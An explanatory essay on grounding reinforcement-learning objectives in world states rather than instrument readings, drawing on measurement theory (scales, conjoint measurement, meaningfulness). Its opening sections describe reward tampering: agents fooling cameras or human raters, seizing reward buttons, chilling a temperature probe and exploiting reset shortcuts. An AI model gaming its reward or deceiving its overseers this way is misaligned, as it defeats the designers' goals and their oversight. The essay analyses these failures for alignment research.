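# Can measurement theory ground objectives defined over world states rather than sensor readings?

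## What is the difference between wanting a state of the world and wanting a sensor reading?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act by maximizing a number that stands in for a goal. A designer who wants a clean office or a safe store of medicine has to turn that wish into a rule for awarding points, and the program then searches for behaviour that earns many of them. The wish is about the world, but the points usually come from something that registers only part of it, such as a camera, a thermometer or a person clicking "good" or "bad". Measurement theory is the mathematical and philosophical study of when numbers can represent relations among things, so it is a natural place to look for a way to make the points refer to the world.

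The program is the *agent*, and what it does at each step is an *action*. A *world state* is how things are in the agent's environment at a given time, whether or not anyone observes it. An *instrument* is anything that produces *readings* from world states, such as a camera, a unit test (a small program that checks another program) or a human rater. The agent or its trainer receives these readings. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers, and the agent's task is to maximise their accumulated total. Designers who cannot write this rule by hand can learn one from human judgments, and the learned rule is called a *reward model*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a version in which the system has to learn the "human judgment" reward function from people's evaluations of what it does. A reward model is therefore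 both a reward function and an instrument, because it takes in behaviour and produces a score.

An agent wants a state of the world if the objective it maximises depends on that state (a *state-based objective*). It wants a reading if its objective depends only on readings (a *reading-based objective*). "Wanting" in this sense implies nothing about feelings.

Standard usage does not clearly separate world states from sensor readings. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a "state" can be whatever information the agent acts on, including sensor readings. One of its examples is a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical, where the "states" are mostly thermocouple and other sensory readings. The chapter also defines the agent narrowly, treating its motors, its sensors and the computation of reward as part of the environment. The agent must not be able to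 change the reward computation arbitrarily, because that computation defines the task. This stipulation is reasonable for the mathematics but less safe as a description of hardware. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could reach it.

### The decision process

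The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot that moves around an office building and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot's actions change the state of the world with certain probabilities, but the robot never sees the state. It gets an observation whose probability depends on the state and on the action it has just taken.

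The agent takes an action *a*, the world ends up in a state *s*, and the instrument produces a reading *o* with probability O(o | s, a), where O is called the channel. The channel's dependence on *a* matters because it lets the action affect the reading directly, as well as through the state.

Kaelbling and colleagues attach reward to world states and actions. Their planner starts with the reward structure and "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", so the objective is state-based by assumption and the reward doesn't have to come from a sensor. Outside such a problem, somebody has to compute the reward from the information available. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) models that situation with two functions. The *intended reward* R*(s) depends on the true state, while the *implemented reward*, written here as R(o), depends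 only on the reading. The agent optimises R(o) and never observes R*(s), which the designer uses to judge the result. Africa and Ting call an action "task-focused" if it affects the reading only through the state, so that O(o | s, a) = O(o | s). Raising the reading by acting on the instrument instead is *tampering*.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes a similar distinction. Each of its test environments has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. The designers can write the performance function because they built the environment and can look up any fact about it, which nobody can do for a real office.

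Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish "subjective" from "objective" goals. A subjective goal is a preference over histories of what the *agent* observes and does, while an objective goal is a preference over histories of what the *designer* observes. The word "objective" can mislead, because a designer's observation is still a reading. The designer may see more than the agent does, but that alone does not make the goal depend on the state of the world.

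### The apricot on the plate

In practice, the difference may not matter at all for a weak agent. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), gives a simple example. The designers want the agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate. So R*(s) is 1 when a real apricot is on the plate, and R(o) is 1 when the signal arrives.

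As long as the signal coincides with real apricots, an agent that learns to produce the signal also learns to produce apricots. Arbital lists four ways the agent might get the signal without real apricots. It might fool the person with easy-to-make fakes, gain control of the physical button, change the relation between the button and the signal it receives, or take over the signal channel. In all four cases R(o) is 1, but the plate may be empty or hold painted wax.

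Even simple machines can fool the observer. Africa and Ting describe a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that the object appeared grasped. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives an even simpler hypothetical case, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes.

The apricot example also has a mathematical version. Let the variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, with E₁ equal to 1 when the apricot is on the plate. During a first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for instance by clipping every number it outputs to the range from 0 to 0.5. Under this restriction, some of the variables stay at zero, and as long as they do, the reward equals E₁ exactly. When the designers lift the restriction, those variables can change, and some of their settings produce reward without an apricot, with less effort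 than producing an apricot takes. Arbital predicts that an agent under current training methods would learn to produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier route afterwards.

The reward rule is the same in both phases, and the only difference is that the agent has more options in the second. Good behaviour in the first phase cannot show which objective the agent has, because the same actions are best under both objectives there. Watching for longer would not help unless the new options became available.

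Arbital describes its toy problem as untested, but a later experiment, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tests a similar one. The agents learned small grid-world tasks with the help of an intrinsic reward, an extra training signal found by an automated search. All 20 runs solved the task when the agent could not reset that signal, but only 4 of 20 did when it could. The average performance score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents trained on the task reward alone, though this last comparison used different random seeds and had no registered statistical test. The agents also used the reset action dozens of times per episode, but this is weaker evidence than the drop in performance, since long failing episodes leave time for many resets anyway. The experiment confirms that an available shortcut can ruin a signal that otherwise works well. Unlike in Arbital's problem,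 however, the shortcut was available during training, so the experiment does not test whether an agent with good habits would abandon them on meeting a new shortcut.

### The vaccine store

As a second example, suppose a controller must keep vaccine between 2 and 8 °C but receives only the output of a temperature probe. Its only two actions are cooling the store and chilling the probe.

| Action | Probability of an in-range reading | Probability that the vaccine is safe |
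|---|---|---|
| Cool the store | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chill the probe | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The numbers are invented. "Safe" means only that the vaccine itself is between 2 and 8 °C.

Let R(o) be 1 if the reading is in range and 0 otherwise, and let R*(s) be 1 if the vaccine is safe and 0 otherwise. The expected value of each reward is the probability in the table. A controller that maximises R(o) chills the probe, because 0.99 is more than 0.95. A controller that maximises R*(s) cools the store, because 0.95 is more than 0.30. Over a hundred such decisions, the reading-based controller gets about 4 more in-range readings than the state-based one and about 65 fewer batches of safe vaccine.

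The same figures bound how often the probe reads in range while the vaccine is unsafe. After chilling, the reading is out of range 1% of the time and the vaccine is safe 30% of the time, so this happens in at least 69% of cases. After cooling, it happens in at most 5% of cases, though the controller receives the same number either way.

None of this requires a faulty probe. A chilled probe that shows 5 °C may really be at 5 °C, but its reading is a poor measure of the vaccine's temperature.

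Where the fault lies depends partly on how the state *s* is defined. If *s* records only the vaccine's temperature, chilling the probe acts on the channel. If *s* also records the probe's temperature, chilling the probe changes the state, the channel can stay fixed, and the action even passes Africa and Ting's formal test for being task-focused. R*(s) ranks the two actions the same way under both descriptions. We therefore need to keep track of which part of the state the designer cares about, because the notation does not specify it.

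A cleverer rule could in principle remove the problem, still without access to the state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, though it often involves long-term dependencies that make it too complicated to use. The vaccine store is small enough to write one down: award 0.95 for cooling the store and 0.30 for chilling the probe, whatever the probe shows. A controller with this rule cools the store. But setting the 0.30 requires knowing what chilling the probe does to the vaccine, which the probe's readings don't provide, and the rule is good only as long as that knowledge is correct. Any objective over states that the agent infers from its readings also depends on such knowledge.

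### Three things "grounding" could mean

Asking whether measurement theory can "ground" an objective in the world can involve up to three questions, here called meaning, reference and pursuit. The theory needs to be tested against each one separately. This division is an inference from the works above, not an established taxonomy.

*Meaning* concerns what the numbers express, such as whether an outcome that earns 0.8 is twice as good as one that earns 0.4 or merely better. Bowling and colleagues prove a result of this kind. If preferences over histories satisfy five axioms, a reward function represents them, and that function is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so its numbers have a definite interpretation as a summary of the preferences. The result holds equally well for histories of what the agent observes and for histories of what the designer observes. A consistent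 preference for certain thermometer displays would therefore also have a reward function, and its numbers would have a definite meaning even if they had nothing to do with the vaccine.

*Reference* concerns which part of the world the numbers are about. A reading of 5 °C could be about the probe, the air around it or the vaccine. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI system a strawberry through a webcam. The teacher means that the object that caused the image is a strawberry, but the system could learn that the arrangement of pixels is one. It could then satisfy its goal with a picture held up to the camera.

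Human labels do not remove the ambiguity, because they sit at the end of a causal chain. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, on Arbital, describes a chain that runs from the farm to the strawberry, to the pedestal where one person places it, to a second person who sees it, classifies it and presses a button. Several links in that chain fit the labels, and the later links fit them better. If the second person slips and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, a concept of strawberries fails to predict that label, but a concept of "whatever gets the button pressed" predicts it. Collecting more labels of the same sort would then favour the second concept.

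Adding instruments only partly solves the problem, because a system could fool all of them at once. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a weighing scale and human labels. The system could satisfy all three without any food by showing the camera a printed picture of a sandwich, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and deceiving the human labeler. They conclude that such training data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal.

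*Pursuit* concerns what the agent does. Even if a manual clearly stated that the target range refers to the vaccine, the controller could still maximise in-range probe readings. Arbital's apricot article makes a similar distinction. Its requirement for reference is a method that uniquely identifies E₁ while the AI is passive and not interfering with the signals. Its requirement for pursuit is that the resulting agent continue to optimise E₁ after it gains enough range of action to interfere. Taylor and colleagues set a comparable standard, under which the system should not rate a strategy of fooling every sensor at once as high-reward, even if it could find one. A vaccine controller that met this standard would rank chilling the probe below cooling the store, even while correctly predicting that chilling the probe gives the better reading.

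## How does measurement theory connect numbers to things?

Measurement theory deals more directly with meaning than with reference or pursuit. Its most influential branch, the *representational theory of measurement*, establishes how much of arithmetic carries over to the things numbers stand for. Numbers often have more structure than the things they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

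A measurement theorist starts with a set of things and some observable relations among them, which together form an *empirical structure*. The theorist states axioms about how the relations behave, and then proves a *representation theorem*, which shows that if the axioms hold, at least one assignment of numbers to the things preserves the relations. A *uniqueness theorem* establishes how much two such assignments can differ. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) describe finding these theorems as the two fundamental problems of the subject. They call a relation-preserving assignment a *homomorphism*, or an *isomorphism* if it never gives two things the same number. Measuring length requires a homomorphism, since two different rods can be equally long.

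### Rods without a ruler

Take a collection of straight, rigid rods. Lay two of them side by side with their left ends level. If rod *a* reaches at least as far as rod *b*, write a ≽ b. If it reaches further, write a ≻ b, and if the right ends are level too, write a ~ b. Two rods placed end to end in a straight line make a new rod, a∘b. An assignment f of positive numbers measures the rods' length if it meets two conditions:

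- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≽ b
- f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b)

Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give axioms that together guarantee such an assignment. They call a structure that satisfies all of them *extensive*.

| Axiom | What it requires of the rods |
|---|---|
| Weak order | Of any two rods, at least one reaches as far as the other; if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c |
| Monotonicity | If a ≽ b and c ≽ d, then a∘c ≽ b∘d |
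| Associativity | (a∘b)∘c ~ a∘(b∘c) |
| Positivity | a∘b is longer than a and longer than b |
| Restricted solvability | If a ≻ b, some rod c is short enough that a ≻ b∘c |
| Archimedean axiom | Enough copies of a, laid end to end, reach further than b, whichever rods a and b are |

Most of these axioms must hold if suitable numbers exist. If *a* were longer than *b*, *b* longer than *c* and *c* longer than *a*, no three numbers could match the order. The Archimedean axiom is necessary too. If *b* were longer than any number of copies of *a* laid end to end, f(b) would have to exceed f(a), 2f(a), 3f(a) and so on, and no real number is larger than all of those. Nobody can test this axiom directly, as Luce and Suppes note in *Representational Measurement Theory*, because even if a thousand copies fall short of *b*, a thousand and one might be enough.

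Solvability, by contrast, is not necessary for additive lengths. Narens and Luce class it as a "structural" axiom, one that restricts which collections the theorem covers. For example, rods with lengths of 1, 2, 3 units and so on have additive lengths but violate solvability, because even the 1-unit rod, added to the 2-unit rod, reaches the end of the 3-unit rod.

### Counting copies of a unit

The proof that f exists also provides a way to find it. We choose a rod *e* as the unit and give it the number 1. To measure *a*, we lay several copies of *a* end to end and count how many copies of *e* fit within their combined length.

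Suppose *a* is as long as the diagonal of a rectangle that measures one unit by two. One copy of *a* is longer than 2 units but shorter than 3, so f(a) lies between 2 and 3. Ten copies laid end to end are longer than 22 units but shorter than 23, so f(a) lies between 2.2 and 2.3. A hundred copies narrow the range to between 2.23 and 2.24. No number of copies exactly equals a whole number of units, because the length is √5, which is not a ratio of whole numbers, but the bounds converge on a single value. Formally, f(a) is the greatest lower bound of all fractions m/n for which *m* copies of the unit *e* are at least as long as *n* copies of *a*. The Archimedean axiom guarantees that such fractions exist and that f(a) is greater than zero.

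Numbers found this way also satisfy f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose *n* copies of *a* reach between *m* and *m* + 1 units, and *n* copies of *b* reach between *k* and *k* + 1. Then *n* copies of a∘b reach between *m* + *k* and *m* + *k* + 2 units, so f(a∘b) differs from f(a) + f(b) by at most 2/*n*. Since *n* can be as large as we like, the difference must be zero.

In everyday measurement, people skip this long procedure and read a number off a validated instrument, such as a scale for weighing a steak. Suppes and Zinnes call this "pointer measurement." The scale's maker relies on a physical law about how springs stretch and another about gravity, and marks the dial using known weights. The readings are good if, under standard conditions, they match the numbers the long procedure would have given. A thermometer probe in a vaccine store is also a pointer instrument.

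### How much choice is left

The uniqueness theorem shows that the assignment of lengths can change only by a change of unit, which multiplies every length by the same number. Let g be any other assignment that meets the two conditions, and let α be the number it gives to the unit rod *e*. Suppose that g(a) were smaller than αf(a) for some rod *a*. Then some fraction m/n would lie between g(a)/α and f(a). Because m/n is less than f(a), *n* copies of *a* laid end to end are longer than *m* copies of *e*. But g preserves order and sums, so n·g(a) must be greater than mα. That makes g(a)/α greater than m/n, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out a larger g(a). So g = αf, and the ratio of two lengths is the same in metres as in feet.

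This result assumes that joining rods corresponds to adding their numbers, but other operations can also represent joining. If rods of 1, 2 and 3 units are relabelled 2, 4 and 8, their order is preserved and joining the first two corresponds to multiplication, since 2 × 4 = 8. Suppes and Zinnes regard this representation as just as valid mathematically. However, it allows different changes to the numbers. Squaring them gives 4, 16 and 64, which preserves the representation because 4 × 16 = 64. Doubling them gives 4, 8 and 16, which breaks it because 4 × 8 is 32.

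According to *A Hundred Years of Numbers* (Diez, 1997), the reasons for preferring addition are pragmatic, such as simplicity. In relativity, pragmatic considerations favour a different rule. Narens and Luce describe how physicists could represent the combination of velocities by addition, but light would then have infinite velocity. Physicists instead use the rule (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where u and v are the velocities being combined and c is the speed of light, mainly because it keeps velocity equal to distance divided by time.

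### Scale types

An *admissible transformation* turns one relation-preserving assignment of numbers into another for the same empirical structure and numerical relations. The set of these transformations determines the *scale type*. When addition represents joining rods end to end, the admissible transformations are the multiplications by a positive constant, so length is measured on a ratio scale.

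Structures with fewer relations leave more freedom in choosing the numbers. If the only observable relation is an order, any strictly increasing change of the numbers preserves it. If we record only which things are the same and which are different, any relabelling that gives different things different labels will do. Counting leaves no such freedom, because the number of people in a room does not depend on a choice of unit.

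| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness, which ranks minerals by a scratch test |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | Temperature in °C or °F |
| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | Length, mass |
| Absolute | x → x | Number of people in a room |

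Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit. On both scales, the gap between the second and third temperatures is twice the gap between the first and second. Measurement theorists count a statement about scale values as meaningful only if its truth or falsity is unchanged by every admissible transformation of the scale, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of gaps are therefore meaningful on these scales, but not ratios of the temperatures themselves.

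Adding a relation to a structure can tighten its scale type, as Luce and Suppes show with probability. In a finite set of equally likely outcomes, events can be ordered by how many outcomes they contain. Combining events that share no outcomes works like joining rods, so the numbers form a ratio scale, and the number for the certain event could be 50. Suppes and Luce then add the relation of independence between events, and require the number for two independent events occurring together to be the product of their numbers. The certain event is independent of itself, so its number P must satisfy P = P × P. Since P is not zero, it must be 1, which fixes the unit and makes the scale absolute.

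The five types in the table are not the only possible ones. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, discusses a theorem by Alper and Narens that explains why so few turn up in practice. If the attribute forms a continuum like the real numbers, and its structure does not single out any point, then fixing at most two values determines the whole scale. Fixing two values amounts to choosing a zero and a unit. But Cameron proved that scales on the rational numbers can have any number of free choices. Rizza concludes that the short list reflects a modelling decision that scientists need not make.

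### Comparing differences

The treatment that works for rods does not work for temperature, because adding water at 20 °C to water at 40 °C does not make water at 60 °C. But if two gases always mix in the same proportions, the temperature of the mixture is a weighted average, wφ(a) + (1 − w)φ(b), where φ is the temperature and w is the weight of the first gas. This rule still holds when αφ + β replaces φ throughout, because the weights add up to 1, so temperature is measured on an interval scale.

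*Difference measurement* does not require mixing either. The observer compares pairs of things, judging, for instance, whether two tones differ in pitch at least as much as two other tones do. The theorist looks for numbers φ such that φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d) exactly when the difference between *a* and *b* is at least as great as the difference between *c* and *d*. Adding a constant β to every number leaves each difference unchanged, and multiplying every number by a positive α scales all differences equally. Both transformations are therefore admissible, and under suitable axioms they and their combinations are the only admissible ones.

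Neighbouring intervals can still be joined. One axiom requires that if the interval from *x* to *y* is at least as great as the interval from *x′* to *y′*, and the interval from *y* to *z* is at least as great as the interval from *y′* to *z′*, then the interval from *x* to *z* is at least as great as the interval from *x′* to *z′*. A row of equally spaced tones then serves the same purpose as the copies of a unit rod.

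Equal spacing needs checking, however. In a bisection experiment, people choose a tone that lies midway between two others. If they place *b* midway between *a* and *c*, *c* midway between *b* and *d*, and *d* midway between *c* and *e*, then they should also place *c* midway between *a* and *e*. Suppes and Zinnes complain that experimenters seldom run this test, and that without it they have no guarantee that they have constructed a scale.

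### Two factors and one ranking

*Additive conjoint measurement* applies when two factors together produce something an observer can rank. For example, temperature and pressure together determine the volume of a gas, and a reward's size and delay together affect how much someone wants it. The method requires neither physical joining nor judgments of difference.

Narens and Luce illustrate the idea with filled containers, whose mass depends on their volume and on the substance inside. The ranking below is an invented example of what a pan balance might show if the containers' own weight is negligible. A higher number means heavier, equal numbers are ties, and the numbers show only order.

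| Container | Light filling | Medium filling | Dense filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Large | 3 | 4 | 5 |

We want to assign a number to each container and each filling so that their sums reproduce the ranking. This requires the containers to have the same order whichever filling they hold, and the fillings to have the same order in every container. This condition is called *independence*, and the table satisfies it.

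Independence is not enough. Write r for a container's number and c for a filling's number. The medium container with the light filling ties with the small container with the medium filling, and the small container with the dense filling ties with the large container with the light filling:

- r(medium) + c(light) = r(small) + c(medium)
- r(small) + c(dense) = r(large) + c(light)

Adding the two equations and cancelling r(small) and c(light) gives r(medium) + c(dense) = r(large) + c(medium). So the medium container with the dense filling must tie with the large container with the medium filling, and in the table both have rank 4. This requirement is the cancellation condition, which mathematicians call the *Thomsen condition*.

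Now suppose the large container with the medium filling had been heavier, ranking 5, and the large container with the dense filling had ranked 6. Every row and column would still increase, so independence would hold, but no six numbers could reproduce that ranking by addition. So a few weighings can refute an additive scale, even if they reveal only order.

The ties also show that the two steps in container size are equal, because moving from the small to the medium container, or from the medium to the large, exactly makes up for replacing the medium filling with the light one. The containers can therefore have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the same reasoning gives 0, 1 and 2 for the fillings. With further axioms, including an Archimedean one, the method extends to continuous factors and yields interval scales with a shared unit and a separate arbitrary zero for each factor.

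Krantz and Holman later showed what this has in common with measuring length by joining rods. Narens and Luce explain that carrying a step from one factor to the other and back defines a mathematical joining operation, which the Thomsen condition makes associative. Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) and Falmagne (1976) used constructions of this kind to build scales of loudness.

Conjoint measurement alone cannot establish whether the medium container holds twice or three times as much as the small one. Instead of adding 0, 1 and 2, we could multiply by 1, 2 and 4, or by 1, 3 and 9, and get the same ranking of weights. Physicists settle this by also using extensive measurement, which combines volumes as one joins rods. Narens and Luce point out that density looks like a ratio scale only because of this extra structure and a convention about exponents.

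### From Helmholtz to *Foundations of Measurement*

Measurement theory grew out of two separate lines of work. In 1887 the physician and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked under what conditions numbers can express relations among real objects, and in 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder gave rigorous axioms for quantities like length. In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell distinguished fundamental measurement, which needs no earlier measurement, from derived measurement, such as calculating density from mass and volume. He held that fundamental measurement required an operation like joining rods.

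That requirement was a problem for psychology because nobody can lay two sensations end to end. Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860 to measure sensations by counting "just noticeable differences" between stimuli, but Luce and Suppes object that he assumed these steps were equal. In 1940, most members of a British commission that included Campbell declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible.

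The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose work on loudness was part of the dispute, replied that what matters about a scale is which transformations it allows. He introduced the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio types in 1946. But he also held that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement, and he asked people to judge ratios of loudness on the assumption that their answers would form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce think this is a mistake, because a scale type follows only from explicit axioms about what people do, and asking for ratios does not guarantee that the answers behave like ratios.

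Diez credits the philosopher Patrick Suppes with joining the two lines in 1951. Suppes proved from one set of axioms both that an additive representation exists and that it is unique up to a change of unit. His first version assumed that any two rods can always be joined, which he acknowledged was awkward. It means the collection must contain infinitely many rods, some too long to fit in any laboratory. Later theorists allowed for collections in which only some pairs can be joined.

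The discovery of scales that did not depend on physical joining finally overturned Campbell's restriction. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived an interval scale of utility from choices among gambles in 1947. Gérard Debreu in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964 then developed conjoint measurement, which convinced many more researchers. David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky brought the results together in *Foundations of Measurement*, published in three volumes between 1971 and 1990. They rejected Stevens's more permissive view and agreed with Campbell that numbers need an empirical justification, but denied that only joining can provide one.

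### Is it all about homomorphisms?

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes measurement theory as the construction of mappings from empirical into numerical structures. Rizza argues that this description fits the early programme of Suppes and Zinnes but is too narrow for the work since 1971. On Rizza's account, the purpose of measurement theory is to encode empirical content in symbols from which someone can recover it, and homomorphisms, or structure-preserving mappings, are one way to do this.

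In Rizza's toy example, a sender tells a receiver where three islands lie by dividing a map into 35 squares and sending 35 digits, with a 1 for each square that contains an island. The receiver factors 35 into 5 and 7, draws a grid of that size and marks the squares. The receiver learns where the islands are, even though the string of digits does not preserve the map's structure in the way that lengths preserve the order of rods.

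The mature theory contains more serious cases. A finite experiment often produces a list of equations and inequalities, and the researcher must find out whether any numbers satisfy them all. The nine filled containers above give such a list, with six unknowns. *Foundations of Measurement* warns that data can pass the axioms an experimenter is able to check and still have no suitable numerical representation, so the researcher must still solve the system. Another case is expected utility, which requires two functions at once, one for the value of outcomes and one for the probability of events.

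The code need not consist of numbers either. Reinhard Niederée proposed measuring a thing by the set of all true comparisons between it and a unit. For the diagonal rod, this set would include "one copy is longer than two units" and "ten copies are not longer than twenty-three units". The set replaces √5 as the measure of the rod's length.

It is unclear how much of this is a change of substance. Diez had already observed in 1997 that the homomorphism version of the representation theorem is only a special case, but added that a theorist can always restore a homomorphism by defining a sufficiently complicated numerical relation, even if the result looks artificial. Part of Rizza's case therefore depends on which numerical relations count as natural, though the point about finite data does not, because there the researcher has a different problem to solve.

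Rizza also answers the philosopher Eran Tal, who argues that measurement theory gives a false picture of science. According to Tal, physicists' instruments and theories are quantitative from the start, so physicists do not first observe relations free of numbers and then look for numbers to match. Rizza accepts this about physics but denies that the mathematics depends on the false picture. For example, in one model by Johann Pfanzagl, the data are numbers that people assign to sounds, and the theorist works backwards from them to an ordering of intervals.

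Work with human judges also shows that the axioms can fail in informative ways. In one set of experiments that Rizza cites, listeners produced a sound midway in loudness between two others. If their answers represented an ordinary average, the order in which they heard the two sounds would not matter. It consistently did, so a theory of those answers cannot include the axiom that order is irrelevant.

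Rizza's defence makes the theory more flexible, but it no longer requires every scale to begin with direct observation of the things measured. If the data may already be numbers, the theorems can show what structure those numbers have without showing what produced them. The island code has the same gap. Its digits give the pattern of the islands, but the receiver must already know which stretch of sea they describe.

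## When does a claim about measured numbers say something about the world?

People average readings, compare the averages and divide one by another, and any of these results may reflect the choice of scale more than the things measured. To guard against this, measurement theorists ask whether a statement is *meaningful*, that is, whether its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scale.

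A statement can be meaningful in this sense without being true or sensible. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives the example that a mouse weighs more than an elephant, which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. A statement can also be meaningless even though its arithmetic is correct.

### Two stores and a thermoscope

A thermoscope shows which of two things is warmer, but its marks may not be evenly spaced in temperature. Suppose a thermoscope has three marks, numbered 1, 2 and 4 from coldest to warmest, and we take two readings in each of two stores. Store A reads 1 and 4, and store B reads 2 both times. Since the thermoscope gives only an order, we could equally well number the marks 1, 3 and 4.

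| Numbers on the marks | Store A | Mean of A | Store B | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

The stores are the same in both rows, but a different one has the higher mean, so "Store A has the higher mean reading" is not meaningful on this scale. The mean of 1 and 4 is still greater than the mean of 2 and 2, but that is a fact about numbers and would hold wherever they came from.

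Let *p* be the real difference in temperature between the lowest mark and the middle one, and *q* the difference between the middle mark and the highest. Store A's mean temperature then exceeds store B's by (q − p)/2. So A is warmer on average exactly when *q* is larger than *p*, and the thermoscope gives no information about which is larger.

Some comparisons of ordinal means hold under any numbering that keeps the order. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the condition, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. The share of readings at or below each level must be no larger in the group with the higher mean than in the other group, and it must be smaller for at least one level. If store A's readings had been 2 and 4, they would have met this condition, and A's mean would have been higher than B's under any such numbering. The actual readings fail it, because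 half of A's readings are at the lowest mark and none of B's are.

If a Celsius thermometer gave the same four numbers as the thermoscope, the means would be 2.5 and 2 °C, or 36.5 and 35.6 °F, and A would be warmer on both scales. The order of two means always stays the same, because changing each reading x to αx + β, with α positive, changes their mean m to αm + β. Ratios of means still fail the test, as do ratios of single temperatures. Comparisons of geometric means, which multiply *n* readings together and take the *n*th root, also fail. In one set of temperatures that Ferrante and colleagues made up for Paris and Rome, Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27), but Rome has the higher one in Fahrenheit (48.17 against 46.74).

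"Meaningless" is a harsh word for a claim that fails the test, because the two stores do have mean temperatures, and one may well be higher. Larroulet Philippi, following the psychologist Joel Michell, prefers to ask whether the claim can be validly inferred from the readings, and with thermoscope readings it can't. Ehtibar Dzhafarov goes further and points out that any unambiguous statement that fails the test has an equivalent that passes, which states the constants that depend on the scale. For example, "20 °C is twice 10 °C" becomes "the first temperature is twice as far above the freezing point of water as the second." This is also true in Fahrenheit, where 68 − 32 is twice 50 − 32.

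### Rearranging the things instead of the numbers

A related definition, which doesn't use numbers, counts a relation as meaningful if every symmetry of the empirical structure preserves it. A *symmetry*, or automorphism, rearranges the structure's members while preserving all the structure's relations. For example, given rods of every possible length, replacing each rod with one twice as long is a symmetry. Longer rods are still longer, and if two rods laid end to end matched a third, their replacements match the third's replacement. This symmetry preserves the relation "*a* is three times as long as *b*" but not the property of being one metre long.

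Luce's *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations* (1978) treats the two definitions as equivalent, and Narens and Luce show why they usually match. Applying a symmetry and then a scale gives another scale, and any two scales differ by a symmetry. For instance, doubling the length of every rod changes the numbers just as halving the unit does.

This argument assumes that each scale maps the measured things one to one onto a whole numerical structure, such as all the positive real numbers. A thermoscope with three marks doesn't meet that assumption. The only way to rearrange the marks and keep their order is to leave them where they are, which preserves every relation, including "has the higher mean when the marks are numbered 1, 2 and 4." That comparison therefore passes the symmetry test but fails the numerical test. Narens and Luce describe a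 similar failure for probability, whose structure also has only the trivial symmetry.

Roberts, in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that theorists must also consider endomorphisms, which map a structure into itself but need not reach every member. This doesn't help with the three marks, because the only endomorphism that preserves "warmer than" is again the one that leaves each mark where it is. For an instrument with a few marks, the numerical test is the useful one. But Narens and Luce caution that nobody has established when invariance is enough to make a statement meaningful, or what else to require when it isn't.

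### Permissible statistics

Stevens also listed the permissible statistics for each of his four scale types. On a nominal scale, a researcher may count cases and report the most common category. An ordinal scale adds medians and percentiles, an interval scale adds means and standard deviations, and a ratio scale adds geometric means. Many textbooks still teach these rules, but researchers in psychology, economics and medicine routinely break them by averaging ordinal scores.

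The best-known objection is a story Frederic Lord published in 1953. A statistician averages the numbers on football shirts, which are only labels, to find out whether someone has tampered with the machine that hands them out. The calculation works. When challenged, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from." In their review of the debate, Ferrante and colleagues report that Velleman and Wilkinson similarly argued in 1993 that every operation is allowed once the data are numbers. John Gaito added that statistical tests depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed, which have nothing to do with scale types.

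Townsend and Ashby replied in 1984 with cases in which ignoring the scale type makes a statistical test's conclusion misleading. In 2009, Scholten and Borsboom replied directly to Lord's story. The statistician uses the mean to answer a question about the machine's bias, and they prove that this bias can be measured on an interval scale. The mean gives no information about the players, so the story doesn't show that averaging labels tells us anything about the things labelled.

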